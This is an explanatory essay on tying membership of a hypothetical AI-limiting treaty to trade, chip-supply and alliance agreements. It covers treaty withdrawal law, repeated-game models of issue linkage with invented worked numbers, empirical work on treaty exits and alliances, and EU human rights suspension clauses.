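# Tying membership of an AI treaty to trade, alliance and technology agreements

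## What it means to tie an AI agreement to other agreements

Issue linkage means making cooperation on one subject depend on cooperation on another. Governments have long used it in trade, arms control and environmental diplomacy. An AI agreement would be a binding treaty in which states limit or supervise the development of advanced AI, for instance by capping the computing power a developer may use to train a single system. No such treaty exists. If one did, a major party might later leave. Members could discourage this by tying the treaty to something they value for other reasons, such as access to a market, a defence commitment or a supply of technology.

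Suppose country A makes advanced computer chips and country B buys them under a long-term supply agreement. Both countries then join an AI agreement. The two agreements are linked if the supply agreement lets A stop deliveries once B leaves the AI agreement. Without such a clause, B can leave the AI agreement and keep receiving chips.

The link raises B's exit cost, meaning everything a state loses by withdrawing that it would have kept by staying. It also exposes both countries to collapse risk, the chance that withdrawal from one agreement ends others that would have survived without the link. If a quarrel about AI leads B to withdraw, it can now end the chip trade as well, which would otherwise have carried on. A government considering a link has to weigh the added exit cost against the added collapse risk.

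### Signing, breach and withdrawal

Governments link agreements for three purposes that are easy to confuse. They may want to persuade a state to sign, to punish a state that breaks its promises, or to give a state more to lose by leaving.

In writing on AI, the most familiar reason to tie agreements together is to persuade states to join. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes conditional benefit-sharing, in which the leading AI states promise others a share of their future gains from AI. It also raises the possibility that "middle powers" could open their markets only to AI agents that meet certain standards. Such offers can bring a state into a treaty, but they do not necessarily keep it there. If A delivers all the promised chips on the day B signs, A has nothing left to withhold when B changes its mind. A benefit that arrives every year gives B a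 reason both to join and to stay.

If A wants to punish B for a breach, somebody has to establish that B trained a larger system than the AI agreement permits, and B will probably deny it. Until an inspector or tribunal settles the facts, A must either act on suspicion or wait.

Withdrawal is different because the departing state announces it. B sends a formal notice under the treaty's exit clause, so A doesn't need inspectors to know that B is leaving. But B hasn't broken a promise, because it has used a right that A accepted when they signed. The rest of the subject concerns this case, in which a state leaves lawfully and its partners want it to lose something by leaving.

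If the link covers only breach, a state that intends to cheat can withdraw first and keep its chips. If it covers only withdrawal, the same state may prefer to stay in and cheat secretly. In discussing exit clauses generally, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a treaty that leaves its members too little sovereignty makes violation more likely. A link that heavily penalizes lawful exit could have the same effect, particularly where inspection is weak.

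### What treaty law allows when a state leaves

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the basic rules on leaving a treaty. The United States signed but never ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

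An AI agreement would very probably contain an exit clause. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, among them the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. These treaties mainly regulate the departure of a single state, and none sets out conditions under which the whole treaty lapses.

Arms control treaties usually require little of a state that wants to withdraw. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing state makes that judgement itself, and the treaty gives no court or committee the power to overrule it. The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, and describe the events. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between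 the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause with six months' notice, which the United States used in December 2001.

Other states may still dispute whether a withdrawal was valid. Finke cites North Korea's departure from the NPT as the prominent example and as a reason to be cautious about copying the formula.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement, which might leave little time for a threat to withdraw linked benefits to work. He imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and the fastest planned schedule for one at gigawatt scale is twelve months. Most of the 86 international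 agreements Finke uses for comparison have longer notice periods. During the four months, the departing state is still a member, and its partners can still bargain over what it would lose by leaving.

Partners that want to answer a withdrawal by suspending some other treaty might look to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers breach. When one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with many members, the others may do so if they all agree. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a secret weapons programme might under a disarmament treaty.

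All of this depends on a material breach. The text reprinted by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body of Asian and African states, defines one as a repudiation of the treaty "not sanctioned by the present Convention" or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A state that follows the exit clause has neither repudiated the treaty nor violated such a provision, but one that leaves without notice, or without any right to leave, may well have repudiated it.

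Even then, Article 60 applies only to the treaty that the state has broken. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary had terminated the treaty governing the project, partly because of violations of other treaties. The Court held that only a material breach of the treaty itself is a ground for terminating it. Violations of other rules may justify countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to bring the offender back into compliance. Lawful withdrawal from a treaty is not a violation, so it does not justify countermeasures either.

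The Convention's other grounds are no more helpful. The British foreign ministry's copy, FCDO (1980), lists them: a later treaty on the same matter, impossibility of performance, a fundamental change of circumstances and conflict with a new peremptory norm (a rule from which no state may depart). A partner might argue that B's membership of the AI agreement was a circumstance on which the chip agreement was based. However, Article 62 excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and a withdrawal is hard to call unforeseen when the AI agreement has a clause about it. The change must also radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Delivering chips to B after it has left the AI agreement may be unwise for A, but the deliveries themselves are the same as before.

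That leaves two lawful routes. The first is to write the link into the other agreement. Article 54 allows a treaty to end in any way its own provisions permit, so the parties to a chip agreement can list B's exit from the AI agreement among the reasons for ending it. A clause that appears only in the AI agreement is weaker. Once B's withdrawal takes effect, B is no longer bound by that treaty and can argue that this includes the clause, unless the drafters provided for the clause to survive.

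The second route is retorsion, the legal term for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as cutting voluntary aid or ending a joint research programme. A state may also refuse export licences where no treaty obliges it to grant them, or use the linked agreement's own exit clause. A partner that keeps these options can penalise withdrawal even if no clause links the agreements. The drawback is that B has to guess how A will respond, and A's next government may respond differently. World Trade Organization rules also limit the trade restrictions A can use.

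### Four choices in every link

Drafters of a link have to decide whether withdrawal, breach or both will trigger it. Covering both closes the two escape routes described above and avoids an argument about whether a disputed departure was a lawful exit or a repudiation. Drafters also have to decide when the link takes effect if B withdraws. A link that operates when B gives notice puts pressure on B at once, but it punishes B while B is still a member and might reconsider. One that operates when the withdrawal takes effect leaves the notice period free for negotiation.

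They must then decide whether the consequence is automatic or discretionary. An automatic trigger ends the benefit without any further decision, while a discretionary one lets the other side choose whether to end it. If A's chip makers earn a large part of their income from B, B may reasonably expect them to lobby against a cut-off and A's government to listen. With an automatic trigger, B can't count on that lobbying to prevent the cut-off. But A also can't hold back if it concludes that the cut-off would do more harm than the withdrawal did, which increases collapse risk. Discretion protects the linked agreement but makes the threat somewhat weaker.

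The scope of the link raises the same tension. B could lose a single benefit, perhaps only the newest generation of chips, or an entire package of agreements. The essential-elements clauses in EU agreements fall between these extremes. They name commitments so basic that if one party breaks them, the other can suspend the whole agreement. Drafters can also choose between suspension, which stops obligations for a time, and termination, which ends them. A state that returns to the AI agreement after a suspension can recover its old position quickly, but after termination it must negotiate again and may find that its former partner has made other arrangements.

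Finally, the link may bind both sides or only one. If B loses its chips by leaving but A can leave freely, the link deters only B from leaving. This would be a serious gap in an AI agreement. In Finke's scenario, the members are the NATO states and China, and the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI capability. Departures by the United States or China would do the most damage, and those two states are also the best placed to refuse a clause that binds them. Finke expects that little beyond reputation would hold the great powers to their promises unless they had technical means to halt one another's AI development.

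Weaker states also have reason to worry about broken promises. *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing benefit-sharing promises over time among the obstacles to an agreement, because a leading state may promise to share future gains and later decline to do so. If the link to other agreements binds both sides, the weaker state could suspend something in response, but it may have nothing the stronger state would miss.

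### AI diplomacy in late 2026

No AI agreement yet exists to which a linking clause could refer. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap the capabilities of AI systems. It opened for signature in September 2024. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so all three are still missing. Until the convention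 enters into force, a signatory's main duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose.

The Associated Press described the White House accord of September 2026 as an undertaking by leading technology companies in an article that month, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no foreign state can join it or withdraw from it.

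Talks between the United States and China have advanced since then but have not produced a treaty. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ even on the name: the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

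Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The European Parliament, by contrast, called in a November resolution for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports.

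The US–China talks already cover both AI and trade, so the two could be linked. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that earlier summits in 2026 produced a framework for tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods in each direction and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. So far the two governments seem to be keeping the subjects separate. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, yet Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use. Neither government has announced that tariff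 cuts or chip licences depend on what the other does in the AI dialogue.

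## How linkage changes the incentive to leave: theory and evidence

No authority above governments can force a state to stay in a treaty. Economists therefore study treaties as self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps only because it expects to lose more by breaking them than it gains. Their main tool is the repeated game, a mathematical model in which the same governments face the same choice year after year. The standard models treat both cheating and lawful withdrawal as "defecting", because in either case a state stops cooperating, profits for a while and then loses its partners' cooperation.

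### The choice between staying and defecting

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, uses a repeated game to study links between trade and environmental policy. In each period, two governments set their policies at the same time and then observe each other's choices. Both cooperate as long as neither has defected. A government that defects gains for one period, before its partner can react. After that, both permanently return to the policies they would choose without an agreement.

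A government therefore stays in an agreement if:

one-off gain from defecting ≤ d / (1 − d) × yearly benefit of cooperating

Here d is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next year's benefits relative to this year's. It combines the government's patience with the chance that the relationship will still exist next year. A benefit of 1 in every future year is worth d + d² + d³ + ... = d / (1 − d) today. A yearly benefit of 5 is therefore worth 20 today if d is 0.8, but only 5 if d is 0.5. A government that expects AI to upset existing arrangements within a few years would have a low discount factor, so promises of future cooperation would do little to keep it in the treaty.

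Suppose country B belongs to an AI agreement and a trade agreement with country A, and its discount factor is 0.8. These numbers are invented. Defecting from the AI agreement would gain B 10 at once, perhaps because it could train a larger system than its partners. Staying gains it 2 a year, which is worth 8 today, so B defects. Breaking the trade agreement would gain B 8 at once, but keeping it gains B 5 a year, which is worth 20 today, so B keeps it.

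Now suppose A links the two agreements and responds to a defection from either by ending both. B knows that if it defects on AI, it will lose the trade agreement too. If it defects at all, it may as well defect from both and collect both gains. These add up to 18, but the future cooperation it would lose is worth 28, so it stays in both agreements.

| | One-off gain from defecting | Yearly benefit of cooperating | Value of future cooperation | What B does |
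|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agreement alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | Defects |
| Trade agreement alone | 8 | 5 | 20 | Stays |
| Both, linked | 18 | 7 | 28 | Stays in both |

The link works because B would lose 12 more than it would gain by breaking the trade agreement, but would gain only 2 more than it would lose by breaking the AI agreement. Leaving both would therefore make B 10 worse off. If a technical advance raises B's gain from defecting on AI by more than that, from 10 to above 20, B will leave both agreements. At 22, for example, it would gain 30 in total and lose 28. Without the link, B would have left only the AI agreement, and the trade agreement would have continued.

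If B withdraws lawfully, it has to give notice, so A may be able to suspend trade before B can cheat on it. B then misses the one-off trade gain of 8, and both agreements hold unless the AI gain exceeds 28. The notice period also gives A time to prepare, which probably reduces what B gains by leaving. A link should therefore deter open withdrawal better than it deters secret cheating, provided B expects A to suspend trade.

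Governments already punish violations in one field with measures in another. Limão notes that the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorized Ecuador to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union (EU) in retaliation for the EU's policy on bananas. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi 2018), a survey of the economic theory, calls this enforcement linkage and traces the idea to Bernheim and Whinston's work on firms that fix prices in several markets at once. They showed that firms gain nothing by linking two identical and unrelated markets, because the temptation to cheat grows as fast as the punishment. Similarly, if the trade agreement in the example had the same numbers as the AI agreement, B would gain 20 and lose 16 by defecting from both, so it would defect.

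A government that wants leverage therefore needs to link the AI treaty to an agreement that its partner is unlikely to leave. A short-term trade truce, such as the one between the United States and China, would be a weak choice because neither side can count on many years of benefits from it.

An exception arises when each country cares about a different issue. Limão describes a model by Cesar and de Zeeuw in which neither of two agreements can hold alone, because each offers one side nothing, but linking them makes both possible. In an AI agreement, country A might want country B to limit its training runs, while B mainly wants chips. A chip supply agreement that A would sign only in return for those limits would not exist without the link, so linking it does not carry the risk of collapse that comes with linking an existing trade treaty.

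### Moving enforcement from one agreement to another

In the example, each agreement either holds or fails, but governments also choose how far to cooperate. They can set a higher or lower cap on training runs, and cut tariffs a little or a lot. If they have already deepened a trade agreement as far as the threat of retaliation can support, no surplus is left to cover a shortfall in another agreement.

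Limão's main result concerns policies that governments can adjust in this way. He calls two policies independent if changing one doesn't alter what a government gains from changing the other, as with tariffs on cars and rules on whaling. When one of two independent policies is easier to enforce, linking them shifts enforcement to the harder one without adding any overall, so cooperation strengthens on the harder policy and weakens on the easier one.

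Limão's model uses tariffs and a tax on polluting production to show how linking two agreements can increase cooperation on one issue and reduce it on the other. Suppose tariffs are easier to enforce and the two governments have just managed to reduce them to zero. A very small tariff then does almost no harm, but it reduces each side's temptation to cheat on trade. If the agreements are linked, the governments can use the resulting slack in enforcement to support a higher pollution tax. The two countries are better off overall, but consumers pay more for imported goods. In an experiment by Phillips and Mason, which Limão cites, linking two markets also increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other. Tying an AI agreement to an unrelated trade treaty might therefore tighten the limits on AI but weaken the trade commitments, even if no country withdrew.

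### Creating enforcement

A link can support more cooperation on both issues if the policies are strategic complements, meaning that raising one makes it more worthwhile to raise the other. A government that defects in Limão's model raises its tariff and cuts its pollution tax. If the two are complements, the higher tariff makes the tax cut less attractive, so the government gains less from defecting on both than the sum of its gains from defecting on each separately. Under further conditions, which his model satisfies in at least some cases, losing both agreements also does more harm than the sum of the harms from losing each separately.

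In the worked example, B's combined gain might be 16 instead of 18, and its combined yearly benefit 7.5 instead of 7. B would then compare 16 with 30, so the remaining surplus would rise from 10 to 14, and neither agreement would have to become shallower.

According to Limão, tariffs and pollution taxes are complements only if the pollution crosses borders, governments give it a high weight, and lobbies for producers that compete with imports are not powerful. A tariff increases domestic production, which makes a government that favours its producers less willing to tax their larger output. He also concludes that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries, which may give pollution a low weight.

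In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Giancarlo Spagnolo finds that linking issues adds enforcement power when they are substitutes and reduces it when they are complements. This seems to be the opposite of Limão's conclusion, mostly because the two use these terms differently. Limão applies them to policy instruments, and a defecting government moves his two instruments in opposite directions. Spagnolo applies them to the benefits governments receive. Two benefits are substitutes in his sense if losing one hurts more when the other is already gone. If they are complements, a government that has lost one no longer gets much from the other, so the threat to take both adds little. In that case, Spagnolo suggests that governments might do better to hand the issues to separate national agencies.

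### Chips, AI services and AI limits

AI meets Limão's condition about cross-border harm more easily than the other two. The argument for an AI treaty assumes that a dangerous system built in one country could harm others. It is less certain that governments give great weight to that harm. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has more reason to leave the agreement, and linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for such a government.

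The condition about lobbies is a particular problem for chips. If B is building its own chip industry, its manufacturers gain customers when A stops deliveries, so they may welcome the penalty that A intends as a deterrent. B's AI companies might likewise welcome a cutoff of a foreign competitor's AI services.

Limão derived these conditions for a tariff and a tax on the same good, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. A more direct test is whether losing the linked agreement would hurt B more or hurt it less once the AI agreement had ended.

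If country B buys its chips from abroad, losing an AI agreement and a chip supply agreement together would probably hurt it more than the sum of losing each alone. While the AI agreement limits everyone's training runs, a chip shortage costs B money and slows its industry. In an unrestrained race to build more capable systems, the same shortage could leave B far behind. Linking the agreements therefore strengthens enforcement, though less so if B has a large stockpile or can make comparable chips itself.

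The effect is the opposite for A, which sells the chips. If the AI agreement collapses, A can use the chips it no longer sells to B, and they are most valuable to A during a race. Losing the chip trade therefore hurts A less once the AI agreement has ended. A clause with the same terms for both countries would still deter the buyer more than the seller.

AI services look less promising than chips. Suppose B's companies depend on an AI system in A, and the AI agreement prevents B from building its own. Losing access would hurt them badly, but once B has left the agreement it is free to build a replacement, so the loss matters less. Trade in furniture or soybeans has little effect on an AI race either way, so linking it would mainly move enforcement from trade to AI.

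### Bringing outsiders in

A link also affects states that never joined. Countries outside an AI agreement would share in the safety it provides without accepting its limits, so each has a reason to stay out. Conconi uses the term participation linkage for tying such an agreement to another one whose benefits members can deny to outsiders. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, applies this idea by restricting trade with states outside the agreement.

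Currarini and Marchiori (2022), in *Issue linkage*, use a model of how states form coalitions to examine when linkage makes countries better off overall. If the linked issues are independent, linkage reduces welfare unless the less critical issue is almost perfectly excludable, meaning that members can keep nearly all of its benefits from outsiders. If the issues are complements, linkage can enlarge cooperation generally and raise welfare.

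This condition is hard for trade to meet. If B can buy A's chips through a third country, or get a close substitute from a non-member, A can't fully exclude B. Limão observes that the benefits of tariff cuts are easier to withhold than those of many environmental measures, but that doesn't mean they can be withheld "almost perfectly".

Conconi and Perroni consider a rule that states may cooperate on trade only if they also cooperate on the environment. The rule is more likely to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the trade stakes, and when outsiders could otherwise benefit from a partial environmental agreement. It can backfire when compliance is burdensome and there is little to gain by free-riding, because a single country may then find it attractive to stay out of both agreements. A leading AI power might be in that position, because it would give up a great deal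 by accepting limits and gain little from a partial agreement among weaker states.

Conconi also describes a side effect of offering trade benefits in return for cooperation on other issues. In a later model by Limão, a large country may raise its tariffs against outsiders to make its offer to members look more generous. By the same reasoning, a chip exporter might keep its export controls stricter than security requires so that it can offer to relax them for countries that join an AI agreement.

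### Weighing deterrence against collapse

When governments draft a link, they can't know how much a member will later gain by leaving. They can only estimate how far the link would reduce the chance of an exit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B has a 30% chance of leaving the AI agreement without a link and a 12% chance with one. The AI agreement is worth 100 to its members and the linked agreement 60. If the link is in place and B leaves, both agreements end.

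The link reduces the chance of losing the AI agreement by 18 percentage points, an expected gain of 18. B still has a 12% chance of leaving, in which case the linked agreement collapses too, an expected loss of 7.2. The net benefit is 10.8, so the link is worth having.

The break-even point is the exit chance p at which the gain equals the cost:

100 × (0.30 − p) = 60 × p

This gives p = 18.75%. If the link only reduced B's chance of leaving to 20%, the members would be worse off, even though exits would become a third less likely. They would gain 10 from the AI agreement but expect to lose 12 from the linked one.

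The break-even point falls as the linked agreement becomes more valuable. If the agreement were worth 300, the link would have to bring the chance of exit below 7.5%. A more valuable agreement also gives B more to lose, so it may well deter exit better, but deterrence has to improve enough to justify the greater risk.

Narrowing the penalty has the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that the whole linked agreement ends for good, as the EU's package of agreements with Switzerland would if either side ended one of them. If B stood to lose only a part worth 15, the link would be worthwhile as long as the chance of exit was below about 26%. A narrow penalty can therefore make sense even if it deters only a little.

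These figures also assume that the other members always impose the penalty. If they might not, the expected loss from a collapse is smaller, but the penalty also does less to deter B from leaving.

### Threats that also hurt the threatener

Ending a trade agreement costs both sides. Before B leaves the treaty, A wants B to believe that A would end the agreement despite the cost. After B has left, the threat has failed, and carrying it out will not undo the withdrawal unless it persuades B to return. A may then prefer to keep trading, and if B expects this, the link does not deter it from leaving.

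The threat of losing trade can deter B from leaving the AI agreement even if B isn't certain that A would cut it off. Suppose B leaves lawfully and continues to honour the trade agreement. In the first example, B gains 10 by leaving and loses future AI cooperation worth 8, for a net gain of 2. A 10% chance of losing trade worth 20 is an expected loss of 2, which is just enough to cancel that gain. If B gained 20 by leaving, it would have to put the chance of a cut-off at 60% or more for the threat to have the same effect. A doubtful threat is therefore more likely to deter a state that is only slightly tempted to leave than one that is strongly tempted.

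Renegotiation weakens the threat even if A carries it out at first. Each year without trade costs both countries money, so both would gain from a new deal. Suppose B defects from both agreements in the first example, and expects A to restore trade after three years but never the AI agreement. The lost trade is then worth 9.76 to B instead of 20. With the lost AI cooperation, B's total loss is 17.76, slightly less than the 18 it gains, so it defects. To deter B, the cut-off would have to last at least four years, and A would have to resist its own exporters throughout.

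Limão acknowledges this problem. He assumes that governments will carry out the joint punishment, but notes that they might not once a defection has happened. He writes that requiring threats to survive renegotiation typically reduces how much cooperation is possible, with or without a link, and he expects the comparison between linked and unlinked agreements to stay much the same. That may hold for the two identical countries in his model, but it is less reassuring where the threatener values the linked agreement much more than it valued the AI agreement.

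Some designs make the threat easier to believe. An automatic trigger removes the decision from A's government, although A could still negotiate a replacement agreement the following month. A penalty that does little harm to A, such as excluding B from a joint research programme, is more believable than an end to all trade. Other countries or domestic groups may also make A more likely to carry out the threat. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated game to cases where third parties join in the punishment, and where a government's commitments at home and abroad support each other. If A's government has promised its legislature that it will enforce the link, it would lose support at home by backing down abroad. But this connection also means that a breakdown of domestic cooperation may cause an international one.

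A link can also strengthen B's bargaining position. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) points out that states often threaten to stop cooperating because they want better terms from an existing agreement. It also argues that expecting a long future together makes an agreement easier to enforce but encourages states to bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. With the link, B's threat to leave the AI agreement puts A's trade at risk too. This gives A more reason to give in, especially if the trigger is automatic, so A can't protect its exporters by declining to use it.

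### Evidence from military alliances

The most direct evidence on whether linkage makes states keep their promises comes from military alliances. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. These states are prone to invasion, so they struggle to keep allies committed. Poast treats them as a hard case, reasoning that if trade provisions make an ally more reliable here, they should do so almost anywhere.

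He compared buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions with buffer states in other alliances. Those with trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations of the alliance terms and avoided invasion and occupation more often. Third parties also attacked them less, which suggests that potential attackers, too, regarded these alliances as more dependable.

The comparison supports the theory but doesn't prove it. Allies that already intended to keep their promises may have been more willing to sign trade terms, so the terms may not have created their commitment. Poast also measured broken promises and attacks, not lawful withdrawals. Applying the finding from buffer states to "nearly any context" is a large extrapolation. The United States and China would be the hardest members to keep in an AI agreement, and neither depends on an ally for protection against invasion.

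Poast's estimates for signing are more precise. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combines data on alliances that states formed with data on failed alliance negotiations, which earlier researchers had largely left out. It then uses matching, a statistical method that compares negotiations that are alike except for the offer of a link. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that between 1860 and 1945, offering to add economic cooperation raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. That is a large effect, but it concerns whether states join rather than whether they later leave.

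### Evidence on why states withdraw

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) summarise their dataset of actual exits from international organisations since 1914, compiled mainly from news reports. It covers 198 countries and 534 treaty-based organisations with at least three members, and records 488 exits, including forced suspensions. Of these, 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide.

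The organisations range from the World Health Organization to the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, so the average rate is weak evidence about a treaty that would limit a strategic technology. The circumstances in which states leave are more informative. States are more likely to withdraw when their preferred policies have diverged from those of other members, and when their power is declining relative to others. A declining state expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it has reason to press its demands early, while a rising state can wait. Nationalism and populism explain some cases but not the general pattern.

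These findings suggest that a link would be least likely to keep a member in the AI agreement when that member's view of AI changes. If a new government in B no longer believes that the limits serve any purpose, B's yearly benefit from the AI agreement falls and its gain from leaving rises. To keep B in, its losses in the linked agreements would have to outweigh this larger gain.

The study also found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than others. This counts against the fear that penalties drive members away, but it doesn't show that penalties keep them in. The study did not test whether losing a trade or defence agreement reduces withdrawals.

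By some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to change an organisation when other means have failed. In 2018, for example, the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail. It negotiated lower costs for itself and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. If another agreement had ended automatically when the United States gave notice, that agreement would have been lost over a postage dispute, even though the United States stayed in the union. This is a good reason to make a link take effect only when the withdrawal does.

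About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later rejoin it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under President Reagan and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave a third time. Such reversals are a reason to suspend benefits rather than terminate the linked agreement, but they also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to recover its benefits after the next election has less to fear from losing them.

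One exit doesn't usually set off others, but the departure of a powerful state makes them more likely. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. But in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations. In a later summary, they add that losing an economically powerful member can help an organisation survive, because the remaining members agree more. Losing founding members, however, increases the risk that it will die.

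An AI agreement's most powerful members would probably also be its founders, so this evidence gives no clear prediction of what would happen if the United States or China left. It does suggest that the design test above understates both the benefit of preventing an exit and the harm if the link fails. If a founder's exit endangers the whole AI agreement, preventing it is worth more than keeping one member. If the link fails and several states leave in turn, each departure may bring down another linked agreement. Other members also watch what happens to the first state that leaves, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that seeing it suffer for leaving can deter them from following.

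## EU human rights clauses and the suspension of agreements

For more than thirty years, the European Union (EU) has tied its agreements with other countries to democracy and human rights. If a partner government overthrows democracy or seriously violates human rights, the EU may cut aid, withdraw trade preferences or suspend the whole agreement. The clauses do not require it to act, so the EU's record shows how often it uses such a link when it has the choice.

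An essential-elements clause makes respect for human rights and democratic principles an essential element of an EU agreement. A non-execution clause lets either party take "appropriate measures" if the other breaks that commitment.

The first clause names human rights as an essential element of the agreement, so jailing political opponents can amount to a material breach under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. Without the clause, a government could jail its opponents while still charging the tariffs it promised, and its trade partners would have no breach to act on. The second clause sets out what the other party may do in response to a breach, and in what order.

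### From Lomé to Samoa

The clauses grew out of development aid. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, suspended aid to Uganda in 1977, and Moberg's *The Condition of Conditionality* treats that decision as the precedent for what followed. A series of treaties called the Lomé conventions governed the Community's aid to and trade with African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states. The fourth, from 1989, contained the first human rights clause. According to *The Effectiveness of Human Rights Clauses in EU Trade Agreements* (Van Elsuwege and De Coninck, 2022), the clause expressed the parties' attachment to human dignity but listed no specific rights and gave nobody the power to suspend anything.

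Human rights clauses first allowed suspension in the EU's agreements with the Baltic states, which Karzi, in *Trading for Human Rights*, dates to 1992. The "Baltic clause" allowed a party to suspend all or part of the agreement immediately after a serious violation. The EU soon replaced it with the "Bulgarian clause", first used in its agreement with Bulgaria, which requires consultations before any measures except in cases of special urgency. The acting party must give priority to measures that least disturb the agreement, and may suspend all of it only as a last resort. This made the EU slower to act but gave it a wider choice of penalties.

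From 1 January 1996, the revised fourth Lomé convention with the ACP states included the power to suspend. Portugal challenged a similar essential-elements clause in the Community's agreement with India, arguing that the Community had no authority to make human rights commitments of this kind. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the challenge in December 1996.

The Cotonou Agreement replaced the Lomé conventions in 2000. Its Article 9 names human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law as essential elements, and Article 96 sets out the procedure for responding to a violation. The Samoa Agreement, signed in November 2023, replaced Cotonou and keeps the same basic mechanism. The European Centre for Law and Justice, a campaign group, objects to the threat of suspending aid, which it calls "blackmail" in the full title of its paper *Post-Cotonou Agreement*.

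Some of these clauses apply across agreements, as a link to an AI agreement would have to. The EU often signs a broad political agreement with a country and a separate free trade agreement. Its trade agreement with South Korea forms part of a relationship governed by the political agreement, so the human rights provisions also cover trade. The trade agreement with Vietnam makes the link more explicit by allowing appropriate measures under it in response to a material breach of the political agreement. Replacing the political agreement with an AI agreement in that clause would give drafters most of a linking clause.

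The wording of the clauses varies, however. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Types of trade agreements and the human rights clause* (2019) compares the EU's trade agreements with ACP regions. The agreement with the Caribbean states refers directly to Cotonou's essential elements, while others mention only the non-execution clause, so readers have to infer the link to those elements. Bartels, in *Assessment of the implementation of the human rights clause*, a 2023 study for the European Parliament, recommends consistent coverage across all types of agreement and a clearer statement of what the clauses cover.

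The list of essential elements has also grown beyond human rights. The EU's 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom adds the fight against climate change and the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. A trade agreement can thus already include a commitment to limit a dangerous technology as a condition.

### How an Article 96 case proceeds

The Council of the EU's official copy of the text, *Article 96*, requires both parties to exhaust all possible options for political dialogue first, except in cases of special urgency. If one party still considers that the other is failing to respect an essential element, it can invite that party to formal consultations, where the two sides try to agree on remedies, such as a timetable for elections. Since a revision in 2005, these consultations can last up to 120 days.

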